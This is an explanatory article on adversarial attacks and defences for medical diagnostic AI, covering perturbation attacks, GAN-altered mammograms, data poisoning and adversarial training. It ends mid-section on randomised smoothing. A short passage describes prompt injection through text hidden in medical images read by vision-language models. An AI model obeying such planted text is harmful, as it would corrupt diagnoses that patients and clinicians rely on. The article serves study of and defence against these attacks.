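# Adversarial robustness and interpretability in computer-aided diagnosis

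## What computer-aided diagnosis does and who checks it

Computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) is software that analyses patient data, most often medical images, and gives a clinician a finding, a score or a priority. The images may be X-rays, CT or MRI scans, photographs of the retina or microscope slides. The clinician is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images and writes the report that other doctors act on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial CAD product in 1998, for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Early products looked for shapes and textures that engineers had specified, and marked many harmless spots. Most newer ones use neural networks, which learn what to look for from labelled images.

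Adversarial robustness is the ability of diagnostic software to give the right answer even when someone has deliberately altered the input. Interpretability is how well a person can find out why the software gave its answer. How much each matters depends on what a hospital lets the software do and who looks at the image afterwards.

### Six roles, and the human check in each

In the oldest role, computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks parts of an image that may be abnormal, and the radiologist decides what they are. US device rules in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) exclude three uses for a marking device: replacing a qualified radiologist's review, sorting cases by urgency and recommending a diagnosis. The radiologist therefore still reads the whole image, whether or not the software marks anything. A recent example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared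 in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

Scoring software also rates how suspicious a finding is or how likely a disease is. Under the US definitions, the clinician still makes the diagnosis and treatment decisions. The check is formally the same as for marking software, but the radiologist now has a score to agree or disagree with.

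Triage software orders the worklist so that urgent images come up first. Under the US definition, it may not remove a case from the reading queue, and normal care carries on in parallel. A human still reads every image, and the main risk is delay for a sick patient whom the software has ranked low. The timing of the human read can matter as much as having one. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a Singapore clinic where, from January 2025, X-rays that the software rated abnormal went to a radiologist the same day. If the software rated an X-ray normal, the clinic's own doctor could look at it and act at once, and the radiologist's report followed by the next day, sometimes after the patient had gone home.

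Software can also replace the second reader in double reading, where two clinicians read each examination independently and a third usually settles disagreements. Double reading is the European standard in breast screening, while single reading is the norm in the United States, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what the second reader adds, using 99,013 Dutch screening examinations, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's verdicts. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. About nine in ten of those 82 cancers were small invasive tumours or still confined to the milk ducts, and some of the small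 ones might never have caused harm.

A second read is useful partly because it is independent. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a second reader who can see the first reader's decision tends to copy it, particularly a decision to recall, and the case then never reaches the third person. Coolen and colleagues could not be sure that radiologists would read the same way if no second reader followed them. The same doubt applies when the second reader is a program.

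Vara, a Berlin company, received a CE mark (the certificate a product needs for sale in the EU) in October 2025 for software that acts as an independent second reader (Vara, 2025). One radiologist still reads each mammogram, and the clinic still needs a rule for when the radiologist and software disagree. A 2008 trial by Gilbert and colleagues, covered in the systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, tested the idea with early CAD. One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The single reader with CAD recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). All the readers had at least six years' experience, so the result may not apply to less experienced readers.

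Official advice differs on how many people should read each mammogram. The expert group behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests having two readers with AI support rather than two without it, and suggests not replacing two readers with a single reader using AI. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. Guidelines from ten Italian scientific societies, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*, instead use the software to determine which mammograms get one reader and which get two.

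Newer systems draft the radiology report. Aidoc's First Read analyses a chest radiograph and writes preliminary report text, and the FDA gave it a Breakthrough Device Designation in June 2026 (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the device. The radiologist who corrects and signs the draft is the remaining check, and may have a lot to correct. Dr Hong, a speaker quoted by the RSNA (Radiological Society of North America), compared four report-writing models and found that, depending on the model, 28% to 67% of the output was acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the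 image.

In the last role, the software clears examinations without a human read. Vara announced a certificate for this in September 2026, and names IDx-DR, a product for diabetic eye disease, as the first autonomous system in diagnostic imaging. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software does not class as clearly normal. The company's headline study tested a different mode, in which radiologists read with AI support.

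Nobody checks the mammograms that the software clears. Instead, a monitoring system tracks equipment changes and daily performance at each site, and MedTech Dive reports that it can return a site to full radiologist reading when the values leave set limits. This monitoring can detect a gradual decline over many examinations, but it is much less suited to catching an error in one woman's result.

### One chest radiograph, from scanner to report

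A doctor orders a chest X-ray and a radiographer takes it. The machine saves the image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which holds the patient's details and the machine settings alongside the pixels. *Creating a Medical Imaging Workflow Based on FHIR, DICOMweb, and SVG* lists six hospital systems that a typical image depends on, for ordering, scheduling, imaging, storing, inspecting and reporting. The picture archiving and communication system, or PACS, stores the image, and radiologists open it from there to read it.

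*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes how AI software processes CT scans, and the path for an X-ray is much the same. When the technologist completes the study, the archive sends a copy to an AI server, which selects suitable algorithms and runs them. The server returns marked-up images to the archive for the radiologist to review. It sends measurements separately to the reporting program, where a dictation macro inserts them into the report.

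Products differ in what they then show the radiologist. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* describes a hospital that has run a Korean product called Lunit Insight CXR on its chest radiographs since March 2020. The software's result is a second image placed behind the original, which doctors can see just by scrolling down. The software gives an abnormality score from 0 to 100% for each of eight findings, including nodules (small round spots) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). If a score is above 15%, it also outlines the suspicious area. The highest of the eight scores appears in a column of the archive's list, and radiologists can use it to decide what to read first.

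A single product can mark and score images and order the worklist. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes an English trial of a tool that returns a marked copy of the X-ray, labels for the findings and a priority. The radiologist reads the original X-ray, consults or ignores the marked copy, and writes the report.

### From pixels to a score

The Lunit product's network is a ResNet34, according to *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*. This is a common design with 34 layers of calculation. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that the developers trained it on 262,445 adult chest radiographs, of which 146,679 were normal and 115,766 abnormal.

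For the network, an image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first layer slides small grids of weights across it. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath, adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero. A large total means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, an edge for instance. The next layer does the same to the first layer's totals, and so on, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The final layer adds up what is left, again with weights, into a single number z, and a fixed formula squeezes z into a score p between 0 and 1:

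p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.50, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12.

Engineers use a training program to set the network's weights. The program runs labelled radiographs through the network, measures how far each score is from the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It finds that direction from the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each number that enters a calculation. Each slope gives how fast the result changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed.

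A model for an image of only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, might have z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. If both pixels are 0.5, z is 0 and the score is 0.50. The slope of the score is then 1 for the first pixel and −0.5 for the second, so brightening the first by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.01, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.005. A real network also has one slope per pixel, and the slopes differ from image to image, but a computer can calculate them in a fraction of a second.

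Training uses the slopes of the error with respect to the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has the network can compute the slopes of the score with respect to the pixels. These slopes matter to both interpretability and robustness. They show which pixels the score is most sensitive to, and many saliency maps (pictures that mark the parts of an input behind an output) start from them. They also show which way to push each pixel to change the answer, which is how many manipulated images are made.

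### Thresholds and false alarms

A score counts as a finding only when it passes a decision threshold. In the Lunit example, the contour appears when the score is above 15%. Another chest X-ray product, hChestXR, counts scores above 50 out of 100 as positive. Its manufacturer fixed that cut-off, and *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the scores below it were unavailable. A score of 30 would therefore count as a finding in Lunit's product but not in hChestXR. Unless somebody has checked, it also cannot be assumed to mean that 30 in 100 patients with that score are ill.

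Four quantities describe what happens at a given threshold:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged.
- Prevalence is the share of all examined patients who have the disease.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

All four depend on knowing the correct answer for each case. In a Danish study of X-rays from 1,529 patients, reported in RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, two chest radiologists determined the correct answer, and a third resolved disagreements. The Dutch screening study relied on about two years of follow-up.

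Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect software and 0.5 for random guessing. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC does not depend on prevalence, because each comparison uses one patient from each group.

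Prevalence does enter into the clinic. Reported figures for disease on chest radiographs run from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, whereas 44% of the Lunit training images were abnormal. Suppose that the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve, and that those of ill patients follow the same curve shifted up by 2.56 standard deviations. The AUC is then about 0.965, which most developers would be pleased with. A threshold halfway between the two curves gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A stricter one gives 99% specificity but only 59% sensitivity. For 10,000 patients the results are:

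| | Halfway threshold, 20% prevalence | Halfway threshold, 1% prevalence | Strict threshold, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 90 | 59 |
| Missed | 200 | 10 | 41 |
| False alarms | 800 | 990 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% | 37% |

At 1% prevalence, the halfway threshold produces eleven false alarms for every real case. The strict threshold removes nine-tenths of them, but most alarms are still false, and the software now misses 41 of every 100 patients with the disease. Low prevalence affects human readers in the same way. In the Dutch programme, 866 of the 99,013 women had cancer, a prevalence of 0.9%. Double reading had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of about 97%, but only 19.8% of the recalled women had cancer.

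Low prevalence also makes software that clears examinations look more accurate than it is. In the middle column, the software leaves 8,920 patients unflagged and is correct for 99.9% of them. A program that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99%. The difference comes from the 90 patients the software catches. Nobody would read the examinations of the ten it misses.

A radiologist with 1,080 alarms and 90 sick patients has to decide case by case when to believe the software. A programme that lets software clear examinations unread has to make that decision in advance for all of them. This raises three questions: whether someone can force the software to give a wrong output, whether a clinician can see why it gave a particular output, and what developers and hospitals must show before anyone depends on it.

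## Adversarial inputs and who could introduce them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, often by changes too small for a person to see. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define it formally. Take a model f and an image x whose correct label is y, and let δ be the list of changes to the pixels. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

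f(x + δ) ≠ y and d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

The first condition is that the model's answer is wrong. In the second, d is the distance between the two images and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker may use. Studies of medical images commonly define d as the largest change in any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε = 0.005, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.005.

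Within that budget, the attacker looks for the most damaging change:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ that stays within ε

L is the loss, the measure of error that developers reduce during training by adjusting the weights. An attacker increases it by adjusting the pixels. If even the worst permitted δ leaves the answer correct, the image has no adversarial example within that budget, though it may have one within a larger budget.

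### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose that a linear model, built like the earlier one with two pixels, reads an image of 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. For one patient with a pneumothorax z is 2, so the score is 0.88. An attacker with a budget of 0.005 darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then lowers z by only 0.00005, but all of them push the same way:

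65,536 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 3.28

z drops to −1.28 and the score to 0.22. On a display with 256 grey levels, each pixel has moved by little more than one level.

Random noise of the same size leaves the score at 0.88. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and z typically shifts by 0.00005 × √65,536, or about 0.01. The attack shifts z 256 times as far because its effect grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. In the two-pixel model, whose weights were 4 and −2, changes of the same size could move z by at most 0.03.

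Neural networks are not linear, but they can behave much like linear models when the input changes only slightly, which Dong and colleagues give as one explanation for adversarial examples. Another explanation is that networks learn any pattern that helps in training, including faint ones that a small change can erase or imitate. A network's slopes change with the pixels, so attack programs usually take many small steps and recalculate the slopes at each one. The standard method of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD).

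Attacks and noise also affect models differently on real images. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, attacked models that read retinal photographs, chest radiographs and microscope images of lymph nodes. As a control, they shuffled the same pixel changes into random positions. With changes limited to 1% of the brightness range, PGD cut the AUC from 0.75 to 0.57 on chest radiographs and from 0.87 to 0.56 on lymph node images. The shuffled changes left both figures unchanged. A hospital that tests its software on noisy images will therefore learn very little about its vulnerability to deliberate attacks.

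### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, it is hard to test a claim that software is robust, because a critic can always think of a stronger attacker.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. When a model has only two possible answers, these goals are the same for a single image, but the direction of the error still matters. A clinic that earns money from surgery gains from false alarms, while an insurer that pays for surgery gains from missed disease.

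An attacker with full knowledge has the model's weights and can calculate its slopes directly. One without the weights can train a substitute model for the same task, work out the changes on the substitute, and hope that they also fool the target. This is a transfer attack. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tried both on three models, for diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax and melanoma. They also tried patches, which are visible stickers that a program has designed to mislead the model. The models' accuracy was as follows:

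| Input | Retinal photographs | Chest radiographs | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, full knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

In the control, shown in the last row, the AUC for chest radiographs fell from 0.94 to 0.54, which is barely better than guessing. The control looks harmless when judged by accuracy, probably because most of the test images showed no pneumothorax.

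An attacker's access to an image is separate from their knowledge of the model. The person who takes or submits an image can alter it before any hospital system receives it, and needs no hacking skills to get access to the image. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who fixes a patch to the camera lens, so the image file shows no signs of editing.

An outsider has to reach the image in storage or as it moves between the scanner, the archive and the AI server, which can be easy. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation by the security company CybelAngel, which found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Being able to view an image doesn't mean being able to change the copy that the software will read, but both depend on the same neglected systems.

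Someone could also plant altered images in a model's training data. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, call this poisoning, and call altering a finished model's inputs evasion. In one scenario from *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), an insider with access to the image archive causes a pneumonia detector to miss the disease in one demographic group. The estimated time to detect the attack is 6 to 12 months, but this comes from analysis of a hypothetical case.

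### What makes a transfer attack succeed

The transfer attacks of 2018 gave the attacker a good deal of help. The substitute had the same design as the target and had learned from the same images. Bortsova and colleagues, who consider transfer the most realistic route into medical software, took these advantages away one at a time. They used two common network designs and a budget of 1% of the brightness range, and averaged the results of a one-step attack and PGD. The table gives the target's AUC when neither model had any earlier training:

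| Substitute model | Retinal photographs | Chest radiographs | Lymph node images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many different images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

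An attacker who knows neither the design nor the training data, and has fewer images, does only modest damage to the first two models. The attacker's images in this experiment differed from the target model's but came from the same public collection, so a real outsider might do even less damage.

Shared pre-training helps the attacker. Many developers save time by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When both target and substitute were pre-trained this way and had the same design, the attack lowered the AUC on retinal photographs from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning that practically every diseased eye scored lower than every healthy one. Even with different designs, the AUC fell to 0.24. The effect was smaller on chest radiographs and reversed on lymph node images, where pre-training had not improved accuracy. Bortsova and colleagues advise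 developers to consider avoiding standard components and to keep design details private. Avoiding pre-training can reduce accuracy, however, since pre-training had raised the AUC on unaltered retinal photographs from 0.86 to 0.94.

The researchers themselves looked at a sample of the images to decide what counted as invisible, and found that a 1% change was already faintly visible on chest radiographs. They did not run a blinded test with radiologists.

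Newer work suggests that differences between models protect them less than these figures imply. Pathology software now often builds on foundation models, large general-purpose networks trained on sometimes millions of slides, which developers adapt to particular tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, used one such model to design a single fixed noise pattern. When they added it to images from other collections, it also lowered the accuracy of six other foundation models. It even worked on two networks of an older and quite different type, whose accuracy on one dataset fell from 93% to 47% and from 83% to 20%.

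The comparison with 2021 is unfair because the budget was much larger. Wang and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 20 brightness levels, apparently out of 256, or about 8% of the range. They call the altered images almost indistinguishable from the originals, yet describe the changes on one external dataset as clear. Even so, an attacker with a fixed pattern has much less work to do, because they don't need to calculate anything for each new image.

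### Generated lesions, and whether radiologists notice them

If an image has been changed invisibly, a radiologist still sees the original anatomy and can disagree when the software reports cancer in a plainly normal breast. This protection disappears when the attacker changes the anatomy shown in the image by adding or removing a tumour. Such a change does not fit the formal definition of an adversarial example well, because it is not limited to a small amount per pixel and the software may interpret the altered image correctly but still be wrong about the patient.

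In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested both a model and radiologists on images of this kind. They had 4,346 mammogram images from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh, 366 of whom had cancer. They trained a diagnostic model on most of the images and used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to build two generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and one to remove it from images with cancer. In a GAN, one network makes fake images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other.

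The diagnostic model had an AUC of 0.82 on 438 test images. It correctly classified 44 of the 74 images with cancer and 319 of the 364 without. After the generators altered these 363 correctly classified images, the model changed its answer on 251 of them (69%). Removing signs of cancer succeeded more often (42 of 44 images) than inserting them (209 of 319).

Five breast radiologists, with experience ranging from under one year to 14 years, then judged whether each of 436 images was real. Half were fake, and the readers caught 29%, 35%, 44%, 51% and 71% of the fakes. Experience did not predict who did well, and the most experienced reader caught the fewest. Zhou and colleagues then showed the readers 100 real images beside their altered versions and tested them on a new set. Two readers improved clearly, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced reader's detection rate fell from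 44% to 27%.

Suspicious readers also doubted real images. In an earlier session, all 100 images were real, but nobody had told the readers this, and they accepted between 53 and 92 of them as real. In the mixed session, the best reader caught 71% of the fakes and wrongly doubted 6% of the real images. At those rates, if one mammogram in 1,000 were fake, she would raise more than 80 false alarms for each fake she caught.

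The experiment was harder than clinical work in some ways, because the readers had no earlier mammograms or notes for comparison and saw the images at roughly half the original resolution in each direction. The resolution was reduced because GANs tend to become unstable on larger images. But the readers were looking for fakes, and half of the images were fake, which made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. They did not have to diagnose anything, so the study did not measure how often a fake would have led to a wrong diagnosis. It also tested only one, fairly weak, diagnostic model. The detection rates are for images from 2021 generators, and there is little reason to expect radiologists to do as well against better ones.

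### Errors without an attacker

Software can also fail without tampering. One cause is distribution shift, an unintended difference between the training data and the patients or machines the software is used with. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute it to new equipment, different hospital procedures and changing patient groups, among other causes. They describe a pneumonia model, trained on data from two hospitals, that had learned to use the fact that the disease was more common at one of them. Image corruption, such as blur from a patient moving, is another unintended cause of error.

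Unlike attacks, these errors arise without anyone intending them. In the linear example, noise would have to produce a change 256 times its typical size to match the attack, which practically never happens by chance. An attacker also chooses which cases to spoil, whereas shift and corruption affect many patients. A hospital can look for shift and corruption by comparing the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses over time.

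Rare anatomy is harder to classify as an adversarial input. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of unusual anatomy, including extra fingers, fused kidneys and hearts on the right side, and 100 matching images of ordinary anatomy. They asked 25 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, simple questions such as how many fingers a hand has. Average accuracy was 71% on the ordinary images and 28% on the unusual ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest on the unusual images, with 44%, compared with 80% on the ordinary ones. Three medical students scored 83% on the unusual images and 91% on the ordinary ones.

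Most of the wrong answers would have been right for an ordinary body. For hands with extra fingers, the models answered "five" 74% of the time. Warning the models that the image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of the eight models tested and lowered it for the eighth. The models rarely answered "unsure" when they had that option.

Mayer and colleagues call these images "natural adversarial anatomy", and they do resemble adversarial examples in that a person sees the answer easily and the model misses it. But nobody altered these images, so there is no original to compare them with, and δ and ε have no meaning. A developer could make a model resist every change within a budget without helping a patient with a fused kidney. It is better to treat these images as rare cases from the ordinary patient population. The figures do not transfer to approved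 diagnostic products or to current models, because the questions tested perception rather than diagnosis and the models were mostly general-purpose ones from 2025 that newer generations have since replaced.

### Text hidden in images

Vision-language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike older software such as chest X-ray classifiers, which produce scores and cannot follow instructions. In this attack, someone plants words in an image, and the model may read them as an instruction instead of as part of the image. In a medical image, the words could sit among the side markers and labels that clinicians are used to seeing, or be too faint to notice. A per-pixel budget is a poor measure of this danger because a few words can change a small number of pixels by a large amount.

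Indirect evidence suggests that text can outweigh an image in a model's response. When Mayer and colleagues gave models a written prompt that wrongly suggested unusual anatomy, the models began to fail on ordinary images whose content was clear. The misleading text was in the prompt, not the image, so the experiment does not measure how often text hidden in an image would work. RSNA has warned more generally that attackers could bypass the safeguards of language models in radiology and alter their output.

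### Motives, easier crimes and the lack of known cases

The argument that someone would introduce adversarial inputs rests mostly on financial motives. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, called medical fraud a $250 billion industry and noted that many US doctors already shape what they submit to suit insurers' software. Some of this is plain fraud, such as billing for a more expensive service than the patient received, but other cases are less clear-cut. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay, and to bill instead for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, which the patients did have.

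The *Science* article describes how this could escalate. An insurer might pay for a mole's removal only if a classifier labels a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest clinic would at first send pictures of other people's moles. The insurer would respond by checking that each picture belonged to the right patient, which is feasible because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. The clinic could then make an adversarial change to the patient's own photograph, which would still pass that check. If it did this only for borderline moles, which experts disagree about anyway, a human reviewer would struggle to prove fraud.

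Drug trials create a similar incentive. If a regulator accepted software measurements as evidence that a drug works, a company could alter the images taken after treatment. A doctor might also tamper with a record for unselfish reasons, such as getting software to approve a painkiller for a patient who badly needs it.

Sceptics reply that anyone in a position to do this has simpler options. In AuntMinnie's *AI-cyberterrorism in radiology*, the radiologist Anton Becker and David Gugelmann, who heads a network-security company, point out that attackers must first get inside the hospital's systems. When an archive is open to the internet, they can do harm without AI. Becker had helped to show that GANs could add or remove breast cancer on mammograms, so he was not dismissing the technique. He and Gugelmann recommend security audits, prompt updates and more funding, since most healthcare organisations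 spent less than 3% to 6% of their IT budgets on security, against at least 15% in industries such as banking. At a 2026 congress covered by MedicalExpo, a speaker told hospitals to assume that someone will break in and to limit the harm an intruder can do.

The two sides are largely talking about different attackers. The sceptics have the better argument about outsiders, because network security also protects against theft, extortion and deletion. But it doesn't stop a clinic or trial sponsor that is entitled to send the images from manipulating them. To deal with such senders, Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured. This would expose later changes, but not a patch on the lens.

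A dishonest clinic is more likely to use adversarial inputs if insurers are good at catching cruder fraud and if a program's output alone triggers payment. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input unnoticed. By that test, software that approves payments is a more likely target than software that sorts a hospital's own worklist. Breast screening software that clears mammograms unread is somewhere in between, because few people stand to gain from a false all-clear, but no radiologist would be there to notice one.

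In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of that group worked, likewise said that adversarial examples had yet to have much impact outside research. Both statements are more than seven years old. The later attacks by Bortsova, Zhou, Wang and their colleagues were laboratory experiments on stored images, and none documents a real attack on a patient, an insurer or a trial. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because an invisible change is hard to prove without the original image.

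## How robustness is built and measured

The main ways to defend a diagnostic model against altered inputs are to train it on altered images, average its predictions over many noisy copies of the image, combine several models, clean the input first, or add a detector that flags suspicious images. All of these have drawbacks, and many published defences have turned out to be much weaker than they appeared in their first tests.

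### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the most damaging change the budget allows. Dong and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, where θ stands for the model's weights:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over every δ within ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the rest is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with the many-step attack PGD. For each training image, it does the following:

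1. Start from the image, usually with a small random change.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss for every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for instance ten times.
6. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the altered image its original, correct label.

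Training with ten steps of PGD takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training. It also requires generating new altered images throughout, because the model's vulnerabilities change as its weights do.

The linear model with 65,536 pixels helps explain why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images. The worst change within the budget lowered z by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights, which came to 3.28. Adversarial training in effect penalizes every weight according to its size. A pixel with a strong clue is useful enough to outweigh the penalty, but thousands of pixels with faint clues may not be, even though together they improve accuracy on clean images. Training shrinks the weights on those pixels, which reduces that accuracy.

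Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* that medical images contain faint clues that models can use to classify them. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. They altered training images until an ordinary model put each one in a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set would look like normal images with wrong labels. A second model trained only on this set still classified 59% of unaltered bowel tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. It can only have learned this from patterns too faint for people to recognise.

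The same team then compared ordinary and adversarial training, with a budget of 4/255 (about 1.6% of the brightness range). The figures are balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Bowel tissue, blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
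| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| All five datasets, attacked | 0.04% or less | 57% to 74% |

Adversarial training lowered performance on clean images by 10 to 12 percentage points in these two datasets and by less in others. It improved performance on corrupted images in every dataset except the one for pneumonia. Adding corrupted images to ordinary training might give some of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks, but Mouton and colleagues did not test this. Their images were only 32 pixels across, which is far too small for most diagnoses.

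Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness and accuracy conflict for certain kinds of data, and lists several attempts to reduce the conflict. One is TRADES, a training method with an adjustable balance between clean and altered images. Mouton and colleagues used it and still lost accuracy. Other attempts use extra unlabelled data, or dual batch normalisation, which scales clean and altered images separately inside the network.

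*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, June 2026) tested adversarial training on a network that measures image quality, so that hospitals can choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable scans. The network detects small cylinders in CT scans of a plastic block and rates how visible they are. An attack that searches for the smallest effective change to a scan succeeded 52% of the time before adversarial training and 7% afterwards. The training did not significantly change the network's ability to detect and locate the cylinders.

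This is encouraging, but the task is much simpler than diagnosis, and images of a cylinder in plastic may contain few faint clues for the network to lose. The attacks also look weak. They succeeded only 52% of the time against an undefended network, whereas PGD had reduced the accuracy of the 2018 eye, chest and skin models to 0%. Balli and colleagues did not test with PGD, and a simpler one-step attack still succeeded about 60% of the time against the retrained network when the changes were around 0.1 per pixel.

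Hospitals that cannot retrain a model may gain robustness by choosing a smaller one. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compared networks of five sizes on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. With ordinary training, all were about equally accurate on clean images, but the smallest network resisted attacks best. Adversarial training made every size more robust but less accurate on clean images.

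### Randomised smoothing

A model that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A program makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the share of copies that get the most common answer and pB the share that get the runner-up. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

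R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05:

R = 0.125 × (1.645 + 1.645) ≈ 0.41

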